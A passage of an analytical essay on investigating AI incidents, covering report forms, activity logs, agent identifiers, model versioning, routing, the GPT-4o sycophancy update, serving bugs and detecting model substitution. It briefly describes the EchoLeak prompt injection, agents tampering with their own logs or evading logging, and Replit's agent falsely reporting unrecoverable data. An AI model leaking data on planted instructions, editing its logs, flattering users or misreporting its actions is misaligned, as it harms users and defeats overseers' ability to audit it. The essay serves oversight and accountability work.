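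The same month, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another security incident, RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. An archive of formal reports would therefore include the wiki but not RubyGems, and a count of those reports would reflect OpenAI's filing decisions as much as its models.

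Where no law clearly requires a report, companies also choose when to report and to whom. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for how it handled the matter.

### Short forms or full causal detail

The people who design these forms disagree about how much a first report should explain. Sidhu and colleagues contrast the European Commission, which first wants a brief account of what went wrong and the likely cause, with the OECD and CSET. Under the OECD's framework, the reporter says whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. The reporter can also select categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error, and can record failures in the data, the model and the system.

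One argument for a short form is that reports may be due before the cause is known. Two weeks after the overdose, B may know only that its assistant gave the wrong dose. If the form requires a cause, B will guess, and it has a reason to blame C's prompt. Long forms also take time to write and read, which matters more if the law covers minor incidents and near misses as well as serious ones.

A short form is also easier for people outside the company to complete. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A customer or a hospital doctor can describe bad advice, but neither can tell a model failure from a system failure.

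Supporters of fuller reports can answer that a short form works only if an investigation follows. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative reports. If an authority receives a thousand of these and can investigate fifty, it will learn very little from the other 950. Structured answers about causes would at least let it compare the cases it has no time to investigate, though working out when two reports describe the same failure is a separate problem.

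Delay can also lead to lost evidence. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* notes in its recitals that relevant information is often scattered, and may be lost or overwritten by the time a developer learns of a serious incident. Under the code, developers keep track of this information beforehand, so most of the evidence can stay outside the report until someone needs it.

Liability complicates the choice. The code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the draft high-risk form carries a similar disclaimer. According to act legal, it is still unclear whether this principle will hold in practice. Even if it does, a detailed analysis of causes is useful to a claimant. Suppose A reports that its outdated dosing table caused the overdose. The customer could ask a court to order A to disclose that analysis under the Product Liability Directive,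 so A's lawyers would want the report to be as vague as the form allowed. A brief first report would ease this concern, but only until the final report is due.

Sidhu and colleagues propose reporting in stages as a compromise. The first report would identify the system, its use, the harm and any suspected causes, and a fuller analysis could follow if necessary. Reporters could tick several suspected causes or "unknown", and would mark dates and numbers of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. The authority would give each incident an ID to link the first report to later ones.

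This seems right about causes, but their template still leaves out some facts that a company could supply on the first day. Naming a part is much easier than proving that it failed. B knows which base model it used and which fine-tune it released, and C can look up which prompt was live, even if neither knows what caused the overdose. A short form could therefore require an exact list of the parts and leave the explanation for later. The EU's draft has a field for the firmware version but none for the base model.

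The July 2025 Grok incident shows why reports should record the versions of the model, the prompt and the surrounding code before they record a cause. Within the week, xAI dropped the explanation that a first-day report would have recorded as the cause. The version details would have helped investigators decide which components to examine, whichever explanation xAI was offering at the time.

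## Activity logs and agent identifiers

An investigator can use a list of versions to see which parts to examine, but needs records that were already being kept when the harm occurred to find out which part caused it. An activity log records an AI system's inputs and outputs at each step. An agent identifier is a label that lets people outside the company point to the right log. The pharmacy's customer would need the identifier so that C can find the conversation, and the log to show what text the model received before it recommended the dose.

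### Three groups of causes

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of AI agent incidents into three groups. They adapt their method from aviation, where investigators work back from a pilot's error to the conditions in the cockpit, the supervision and the airline's management.

System factors are constant and include the system prompt, scaffolding, training data and learning method. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as an ambiguous request, a database that doesn't respond or a web page with false information. Cognitive errors are visible failures in how the agent handled the task, which Ezell and colleagues divide into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. The term describes the agent's outputs and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

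Suppose a saved note records that the customer has kidney disease, which calls for a lower dose. If nothing in the assistant's output reflects the note, that is an error of observation. If the assistant mentions the disease but treats it as irrelevant, that is an error of understanding. If it works out that the usual dose is risky but recommends it anyway, that is an error of decision-making. If it settles on the right dose but enters the wrong number in an order form, that is an error of action. All four could put the customer in hospital, but they need different fixes. B might change how the scaffolding presents saved notes to fix the error of observation, and retrain the model on kidney disease to fix the error of understanding.

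Often all three groups apply at once. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal private data, without the user doing anything. Planting instructions in material an agent will read is called prompt injection. Using public information, Ezell and colleagues could suggest a cause in each group: scaffolding that failed to filter the instructions, the email itself, and the model's failure to treat the email's text differently from a user's request. They couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway, because the public advisories didn't include the logs needed to find out.

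Whether a factor counts as system or context depends partly on who is classifying it. C's prompt is the same for all of C's customers, so C would call it a system factor. B sells to many pharmacies that use different prompts, so B could fairly call C's prompt context.

Ezell and colleagues also separate what every incident report should contain from what firms should keep and hand over only if an investigator asks.

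| Evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted version, or the parts that reveal nothing sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and the scaffolding, with times and anonymised user and session numbers |
| The system | Exact model and system version, links to published system cards, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the wording is | Training methods, test results and a record of changes in each version; in serious cases, access to the code and the model |
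| Tools | Each tool's name, version and abilities, and the data it collects about users | What the agent asked each tool to do, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

No single firm in the pharmacy case could fill in the right-hand column. B's servers record what the scaffolding did, C stores the saved notes, and A may have a copy of the model's input for a limited time. An investigator could combine these records only if all three firms had logged the same session number.

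Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text might show that the assistant misread 44 pounds as 44 kilograms, which would save an investigator days of work. But Ezell and colleagues caution that the text doesn't always match how the model reached its answer. An investigator can use it to come up with good theories to test, but it is weak evidence that any of them is correct.

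### Memory, delegation and autonomy

Pustozerova and colleagues add several things to this list, mainly to help investigate attacks.

In the record of memory use they ask for, the writes show when a false note entered the memory and where it came from. The reads show which later answers relied on that note, so C would know which conversations to check.

Another addition is the chain of delegation, from the person or agent that started the task to whatever carried out each step. For each tool call, the log should record whether the agent was acting with a user's permissions or under a separate account. If an agent deletes a file, this record can reveal whether the agent bypassed an access control or someone had given it too much access.

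They also distinguish the autonomy an agent has by design from the autonomy it exercises during an incident. Suppose C requires a pharmacist to approve every dose. The assistant has little autonomy by design, but if the pharmacist approves 300 doses an hour without reading them, it is in effect working alone. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency, calls this consent fatigue, where people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" by reflex. A log that recorded only the approvals would make C's safeguard look much more effective than it was.

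The log should also include messages between agents. In the overdose that resulted from interactions between three firms' agents, these messages would be the only record of the missing unit.

Even a complete log can be hard to interpret. An agent that operates a website may leave a record of clicks at screen positions, but the investigator needs to know that it pressed "approve". Pustozerova and colleagues call this the semantic gap and treat it as an open problem.

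Their list rests on expert judgement, and they describe it as preliminary. They don't compare investigations that had these records with ones that didn't, and they leave open which items should be compulsory. The case for compulsory records is strongest for memory reads and messages between agents, because no other record could explain the two overdoses that depend on them.

### An identifier for each conversation

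*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each instance of an AI system have its own ID, much as each aircraft has a tail number that leads to its maintenance and incident records. For most of the paper's purposes, an instance is one chat session with one user.

The ID contains an identifier and attributes, meaning any information linked to it. In the simplest version, the identifier has two parts. The first is the same for every instance of a system and the second is unique, as in "pharmacy-4.2:7f3a91". The organisation that runs the system for users would issue it, under rules like these:

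- A new chat gets a new ID, and a saved chat that the user reopens keeps its old one.
- If the user regenerates an answer and continues both versions, each branch gets an ID that links to their common ancestor.
- A fine-tuned system gets a new first part, linked to the original system's.
- An agent that creates other agents passes on a link to its own ID where possible.

These rules avoid some of the puzzles about counting agents, because they record how instances are related without requiring anyone to decide which of them are "the same" agent.

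The attributes could include an incident history, for which Chan and colleagues suggest several levels of detail. For the pharmacy assistant, the history might cover this conversation, every conversation with a certain kind of instruction in its prompt, this customer, all pharmacies using release 4.2, all of release 4.2, or every release. The history of a single conversation would usually be empty, because most conversations end before anyone complains. Chan and colleagues expect such a history to be more useful for long-running agents. For now, they suggest linking each ID to the system card, to a database of the system's incidents, and to the IDs of related instances.

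They illustrate the benefit with the example of a scam. A user's agent creates sub-agents on several companies' services, and each one makes fraudulent phone calls. The telephone company stores the sub-agent's ID with each call. The police follow the links back to the original agent and its user, getting a warrant for the companies' logs if necessary. Tracing fails if the user runs the agents privately or chooses services that don't issue IDs. A user can also break a link by copying the text of one chat into another.

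IDs also create a new danger because people may trust them too much. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge one, or attach someone else's genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures can protect against alteration and forgery, but preventing the misuse of a genuine ID requires a secure link between the ID and each output. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that IDs could help attackers target particular agents and their users. Chan and colleagues warn that users could face false accusations, and that an ID should probably never be the only evidence in an investigation.

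The proposal doesn't fully fit the pharmacy case. Chan and colleagues mostly leave chains of firms to later work, so it is unclear whether A, B or C would issue the ID. B seems the best choice because its scaffolding assembles each input, though C would have to show the ID to the customer. The paper's working definition of an instance also leaves out memory. If a note saved in January causes an overdose in October, the October ID should link to the January session, even though they are separate chats.

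### Standards work since 2024

Standards bodies have since taken up the subject, but their work is mostly still in drafts and consultations. *AI Identity* (2026), an April review, found that no single standard covers the whole life of an agent's identity.

In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, and how to link tamper-proof logs to a human's authorisation. Galluzzo (2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a notice for a talk on 10 November, and still describes the demonstration project as planned. The project's first phase would cover agents inside companies and exclude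 external agents from untrusted sources, such as MJ Rathbun, which approached matplotlib from outside.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed agents in several sessions at its November meeting. One session, called AUDIT, was about tracing what agents do with the authority people delegate to them. Another was about OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one program act on a user's account in another program. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that engineers haven't always been precise about whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. An incident report that copied such an identifier would have the same ambiguity.

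On 10 November the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, adopted the Agent Name Service, whose specifications are still drafts. According to Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), the service ties an agent to an internet domain that its operator has proved it controls, and records the link in a public log. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) would give each agent a short-lived identity tied to verifiable claims, such as a digital signature of its current code and model. The domain name would lead the customer to C. An investigator could use the signature to check whether the code or model had changed, but would miss a false note in the assistant's memory unless the claims covered memory too.

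*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that agent platforms increasingly issue their own identifiers, each in its own format. US official Doug Cossa acknowledged in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) that the government has no unified system across its agencies either.

Most of this work aims to control access by deciding whether to let an agent into an account or a database. It helps investigators only if someone stores the identifier with the action and keeps that record. NIST also warns that people often give agents their own passwords, in which case the log shows the person's account and nobody can tell who acted.

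Identifiers could also connect records that are now separate. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) suggests linking incident reports to government registers of AI systems. If B's report and the register used the same identifier, an authority could look up facts that the report template has no field for.

### Logging under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider (B) and the deployer (C), respectively, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties are among the postponed high-risk rules, and would cover the pharmacy assistant only if it were high-risk.

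Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the articles don't prescribe fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. B could arguably comply by logging every conversation, even if the log didn't show which saved notes the model had received.

Six months is also short compared with the time some harms take to appear. A customer who takes too little thyroid medicine may not learn for a year why they feel ill. A lawsuit may come later still, after C has lawfully deleted the log.

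Saved notes can outlive the log of their creation, so a better rule for them would start the six months when the system deletes the note. C would have to keep only the note's date, author and source for that long, not the whole conversation.

Outside the high-risk category, retention depends on company policy. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If C's product ran under such an agreement, A would have no copy of the inputs and outputs, and the investigation would depend on records from B and C. Ezell and colleagues suggest that firms set a default retention period, extend it when an incident needs investigating, and set a longer one from the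 start for riskier uses, such as financial decisions. Advice on medicines surely belongs in the same class.

### Replaying the overdose

With a complete log, an investigator can rerun the conversation. They load B's fine-tune, give it the same prompt, saved notes and question, and replay the result that the medicines database returned at the time, since the live database may have changed. Because the model's answers vary, the investigator runs the conversation 200 times and a pharmacist counts the harmful answers. They then repeat the test with A's base model in place of the fine-tune, with a plain prompt in place of C's, and with both replacements.

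Suppose these are the numbers of harmful answers in each set of 200 runs:

| | Plain prompt | C's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A's base model | 1 | 3 |
| B's fine-tune | 2 | 40 |

Removing B's fine-tune cuts the harmful answers from 40 to 3, and removing C's prompt cuts them from 40 to 2. B and C can therefore each correctly show that nearly all the harm disappears without the other's layer. But the two reductions, 37 and 38, add up to 75, while the two layers together added only 39 harmful answers to the one that occurred without them. The sum counts most of the harm twice because most of it required both layers.

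One way to get shares that add up to 39 is to add the layers one at a time, in both possible orders, and average each layer's contribution.

| Order | Added by the fine-tune | Added by the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune first | 1 (from 1 to 2) | 38 (from 2 to 40) |
| Prompt first | 37 (from 3 to 40) | 2 (from 1 to 3) |
| Average | 19 | 20 |

Economists call the result the Shapley value and use it to divide the gains from cooperation. B and C receive nearly equal shares because of the method, so the result isn't evidence that they are about equally responsible. The fine-tune adds 1 harmful answer by itself and the prompt adds 2. The other 36 occur only when both are present, and averaging gives B and C 18 each. This equal split fits the data no better than assigning all 36 to C because it added its prompt last, or to B because it sold a product that invited customers to add prompts.

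The shares also depend on how many parts the investigator counts. Suppose C's prompt consists of two lines, one asking for short replies and one forbidding referrals to a pharmacist, and neither has any effect without the other. If the investigator treats the lines as separate parts and averages over all six orders, the fine-tune and the two lines get 13 each. C's total rises from 20 to 26 and B's falls from 19 to 13, although the assistant hasn't changed. Someone has to choose the units before doing the calculation, so the calculation can't determine which units to use.

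Responsibility also depends on facts that the runs don't measure. C would look more careless if B's manual had warned pharmacies not to shorten replies, and B would look more careless if it had never tested its product with a customer's prompt. Neither fact would change the four counts.

The replay is much better evidence of causation. Removing the fine-tune would have prevented about 37 of the 40 harmful answers (93%), and removing the prompt would have prevented 38 (95%). These figures assume that removing a layer doesn't turn safe answers into harmful ones. A court that asks whether each layer was more likely than not a cause of the overdose could answer yes for both. An engineer learns that changing either layer would prevent most of the harm.

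Small differences between the counts may be due to chance. With 40 harmful answers in 200 runs, the true rate is probably between about 15% and 26%. That is clearly different from 3 in 200, but counts of 1, 2 and 3 are too close to tell apart, so the difference between shares of 19 and 20 is not meaningful. Detecting rare failures takes far more runs. If an assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, there is an 82% chance that it will give none in 200 runs, and it would take about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Replaying the request 200 times without a dangerous answer is therefore poor evidence that the customer was mistaken.

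Agents that act over many steps are harder to replay. If the assistant looks up a different medicine on the second attempt, the log contains no result for that lookup, so the investigator has to build a simulated database. Any replay also requires the firm to still have the model.

### Privacy, secrecy, cost and tampering

Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a service like C's. If each of its 500,000 dosing questions a year produced 30 kilobytes of log, the total would be 15 gigabytes. An agent that rereads long documents at every step might produce 40 megabytes per task, or 20 terabytes for the same number of tasks. At €0.02 per gigabyte a month, storing a year's logs would cost C about €0.30 a month and the agent's operator about €400. Expert time would cost more, since a pharmacist who spent a minute on each of the 800 answers in the replay would need more than 13 hours.

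Privacy is a stronger objection. The logs would contain details of people's illnesses and medicines, and EU data protection law requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need. Agents' logs can reveal more than a browsing history. In Flanagan's example, someone asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Even an ID with no name attached can identify someone if enough services record it and share their data.

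This is a good argument for restricting who can read the logs and for eventually deleting most of them. It is a weaker argument for not keeping them, since a missing log may most hurt the customer whose data it contained. C could encrypt the conversations and let the customer or a court request access. For public statistics, Pustozerova and colleagues favour fixed categories over free text, with each category broad enough to contain several reports.

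Reporting can also expose trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who targets a company purely so that its mandatory incident report will reveal confidential information. Firms that fear exposure may report less. Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators could examine sensitive models on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection, which would let them replay B's fine-tune without taking a copy. EU law requires reports of aviation incidents but removes identifying details and protects those who report from punishment, so compulsory reporting doesn't have to expose everyone involved.

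Tampering is the most serious threat to logs as evidence. A compromised agent might edit its own log, so agents should have no permission to write to their logs. The scaffolding can record them separately. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows what a log records can design an attack that it won't record. An agent's own account is no substitute for a log. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told Lemkin that his data could not be restored.

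The company has a motive to edit the log as well. To guard against this, C could send a hash of each day's log to an independent body, which could then detect later changes without seeing any customer's data. The hash wouldn't reveal an entry that C left out on the day itself, so an investigator would also need to compare C's log with B's. The two firms would probably blame each other for the overdose, so either would find it hard to dispute a record that matches in both logs.

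## Updates, routing and retired models

Even two matching logs may not establish which model recommended the overdose, because they may record only the model name that B's software requested. Suppose both logs from March give the name "A-Model 5", and in September an investigator asks A for A-Model 5 and reruns the conversation. A may have changed the model since March, or a different model may have answered the customer.

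Some model names are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer version. On OpenAI's service for developers, "gpt-4o" was an alias, while "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" meant one dated version. If B's code uses an alias, B's product can change without anyone at B touching it. Dated names are better evidence of what was running, but they usually cover only the model. A can still change the filters that check each request, the software that runs the weights, or the hardware.

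In April 2024 some users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. In a comment that Willison quotes, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that "The model file never changes". He said that tens of thousands of servers were running the same file with the same software, and that Anthropic saw nowhere that drift could happen. By September 2025 Anthropic had found three faults that made Claude's answers worse, none of which it attributed to the model file.

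### Requests that another model answers

Routing means choosing which model or server handles a request. Anthropic uses it as a safeguard in Claude Fable 5, which it launched on 9 June 2026. Classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse, check each request. At launch, if they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt to copy Fable's abilities into another model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says this affects under 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic promises there to tell users whenever it happens.

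In the same launch, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, to selected security organisations. An incident database sorted by product name would therefore separate failures that came from the same weights, and would file some of Opus 4.8's failures under Fable 5.

The routing has also changed since June. Anthropic suspended both models three days after launch because of a US government directive. When it brought Fable 5 back, Anthropic acknowledged that a new classifier was flagging more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a later arrangement, in which flagged biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. A toxicology question that Opus 4.8 answered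 in June might go to Opus 5 in October, under the same product name.

Toxicology is close to what a pharmacy's customers ask about. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including memory and files, so a saved note could trigger a switch even if the customer's question wouldn't. In Anthropic's own apps, a label on the reply shows which model answered. Firms like B use the API, the interface for other companies' software, and must set up any switch to a second model themselves. If B does so, it has chosen that model too and should have tested the doses that model gives.

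A label does not help if the developer doesn't tell users about a change. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model's 319-page system card disclosed another safeguard, which weakened answers about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers objected, the company apologised and decided to make the safeguard visible. Until then, a log could have correctly recorded the model as Fable 5 without showing that Anthropic had deliberately limited the answer.

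### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o more flattering lasted only a few days, but ChatGPT users got several configurations under the same name. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| 2025 | What ran under the name GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | The earlier version |
| 24–25 April | Either version, while OpenAI introduced the update |
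| 25 April to late on 27 April | The updated version |
| Late on 27 April to 28 April | The updated version, with changes to the system prompt to reduce the harm |
| 28 April, for about 24 hours | Either version, while OpenAI reversed the update |
| After that | The earlier version |

OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery, although each change had looked beneficial alone.

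Testing changes one at a time can't reveal a fault that appears only when they are combined. A developer only has to test the combination it plans to release, and OpenAI tested that combination. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. No pre-launch evaluation measured flattery specifically. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

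Suppose a user stopped taking a prescribed medicine on 26 April because ChatGPT had praised the idea. An incident report that named only "GPT-4o" would be too broad, since OpenAI had released five major updates to the model since its launch in May 2024. Under the European Commission's guidelines, these versions would probably all count as the same model. Naming the thumbs-up signal instead would be too narrow, and no outsider could have done so at the time. Even OpenAI named the signal as a cause only in an early assessment, and it didn't describe retraining the model without each change in turn.

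The best unit for a first report was the dated release together with its system prompt at the time. These identify what OpenAI needed to withdraw and what an investigator would need to test. For example, a complaint from the Monday morning would concern a model that OpenAI had already partly corrected through its prompt. The report should also record whether memory was on, because OpenAI had seen memory make the flattery worse in some cases.

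OpenAI's release process is the better unit for preventing a repeat. The company overruled the testers' warnings. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, and to announce even subtle updates. It hadn't announced this update in advance, so most of the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week had no reason to think they were talking to a new version.

### Faults outside the weights

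In August and early September 2025, some Claude users got noticeably worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) attributes this to infrastructure bugs alone, which implies that the weights were unchanged.

The most widespread bug was in routing. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for an upcoming feature that would let the model read much more text at once. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it reached 16%.

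Another bug made very unlikely words likely, so English answers sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and separate code picks from the most likely ones. The remaining bug affected this selection step, sometimes excluding the most likely token. With this bug, a pharmacy assistant could show a customer the wrong dose even if the model's weights gave the correct dose the highest probability.

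The risk depended on how people reached the model. The routing bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% through Google's. But about 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Two pharmacies could have used the same version of Claude in the same hour and had very different chances of getting a bad answer. Hardware matters too, because Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, each with its own optimisations, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

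A replay using the correct weights would probably miss faults like these. At the initial rate of 0.8%, an investigator would need more than 370 separate conversations for a 95% chance of reaching a misconfigured server at least once, and that server might still give a good answer. Repeating the question within one conversation would be less useful, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. After Anthropic fixed the bug, replays could no longer reproduce it.

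Anthropic had trouble finding the faults. Its evaluations didn't detect them, and Willison (2025) quotes its admission that privacy controls kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with a server change made that day. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed two faults, and three days later the company added Claude Opus 3 to the models affected. It published a full account of all three faults on 17 September.

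Serving infrastructure isn't among the four system factors that Ezell and colleagues describe as causes of incidents, though they note that the list is incomplete and that reporting schemes could add to it. Reporting schemes should add serving infrastructure, because someone choosing among those four factors in this case would have had to blame a part that was working.

The reverse happened in spring 2026, when the API worked normally and the product built on it did not. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes complaints about its programming tool to three changes: a lower default for how much the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a prompt edit to make it less wordy. The changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a general decline. An outsider who tested the same models through the API would have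 found nothing wrong.

### Detecting changes from outside

Customers can run their own tests for changes like these. In a well-known early paper from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In their revised results, accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of GPT-4's code that would run exactly as given fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around it. A change like that could break B's product even if the model hadn't become worse at programming.

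Newer methods are cheaper and can detect much smaller changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the letter "x" and records the probabilities the service reports for the most likely next tokens. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages from two periods. It then shuffles the results between the periods many times to see how often chance alone would produce as large a difference. On small models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

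Researchers monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) every hour for over four months and found 37 likely changes. All but three involved models with public weights. At least three quarters of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host open models, so this doesn't show that closed models are more stable. The method also works only when a service reveals the model's output probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, did.

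A later method needs only the text of the reply. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where the model is almost equally likely to start its reply with either of two words. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the words stops appearing. If the tie is exact, three samples from an unchanged model will all give the same word a quarter of the time. The probability of that happening on all of five independent prompts is (1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024, or about one in a thousand.

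They used this method to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. B's software could have kept requesting version 0.3 by its full name, and B's logs would have recorded that name.

Some companies may substitute models to save money. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints from three resellers, 11 failed a test of whether they were running the model they advertised. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service but about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that worse answers don't prove substitution, and that a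 failed identity test is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it or show intent.

A dishonest host could make substitution harder to detect by using a cheaper model for only one request in ten. *API-TAIL* (2026), a test from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual replies that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. It first adjusts for differences that affect all replies, such as the temperature setting, because honest hosts run the same model in different ways. With 200 requests, it detected one-in-ten substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints less than 7% of the time.

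But *API-TAIL* needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most closed models. It also detected nothing at that rate in one setting where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. *KBF* (2026) needs no weights because it compares a suspect service with the official one. It caught all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. That would help B check a reseller, but if the developer has changed the model, the official service is no longer a fixed reference.

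All these tests are more useful for monitoring a service than for explaining a single overdose. A flag means that the host was probably substituting some replies, but it doesn't show that the customer received one. B or C would also have to start before the harm, because samples can't be collected retroactively.

### What survives a retired model

A developer retires a model by ending access to it. The weights may still exist, but neither B nor the customer's expert can run them anymore. For example, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 while lawsuits over its behaviour were pending.

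In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models in significant internal use from then on. Anthropic's reasons included research, users' attachment to particular models, and the possible interests of the models themselves. The promise should also help claimants, because a court can order a company to give an expert access to weights it still has.

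However, the promise covers weights, not the classifiers, prompts and serving software around them. Anthropic could keep all its weights from August 2025 and still be unable to recreate the routing bug. It's also unclear whether a version that a developer withdraws after three days, as OpenAI did, would count as a separate released model.

The law does little to fill these gaps. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years, but investigators can't rerun a model from its documentation. American courts expect companies to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, but the evidence may already be gone by then. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models, including from business customers, for 30 days and then deletes it in almost all cases. A customer who complains in the second month would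 have to rely on B's and C's records.

Storage cost isn't a good reason to delete weights. At €0.02 per gigabyte a month, a 140-gigabyte model costs €2.80 a month, or €336 over ten years. Keeping the model usable costs more, because someone has to maintain the old software and perhaps old chips, and protect the file from theft. If A publishes its weights, B can keep its own copy. Mistral's weights are public, so an investigator can still test version 0.3 whatever Together AI does with the name.

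### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulators already have a way to deal with products that change. In 2022 the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024. In this plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new application. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, changes that the provider planned and documented at the initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

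Suppose the pharmacy assistant were such a device. B's plan might allow it to retrain the model every three months if each release answered at least 99% of 2,000 dosing questions correctly, with no age group below 98%. The regulator would then approve a range of possible products instead of a single version. If the plan instead compared each release only with the one before, and allowed each to be half a percentage point worse, ten updates could lower accuracy by five points without violating the plan.

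A plan can control only the changes its owner knows about. If A updates the base model behind an alias, B can't test the new version before customers use it. B would need a dated version from A, and notice before A retired it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes a voluntary plan of this kind for ordinary businesses. They would write down the behaviour they depend on, build tests for each type of risk and hold back any update that fails. Its trial used Claude's web interface, which didn't show fixed version identifiers, so the testers had to track versions by displayed name and time.

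Change control plans are a good model for products like B's, where the purpose is narrow and someone can grade the answers. They suit a general chatbot less well. OpenAI tested its April update before release and the results looked good, so a plan built on the same tests would have allowed it. An approved plan also wouldn't show which release a particular customer used.

### A dated record of the whole configuration

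The most direct remedy is to attach a record to each reply of everything that produced it. That record should include C's prompt and saved notes, but the incidents above show that A has to contribute to it as well.

| Entry in the record | Case in which it would have helped | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
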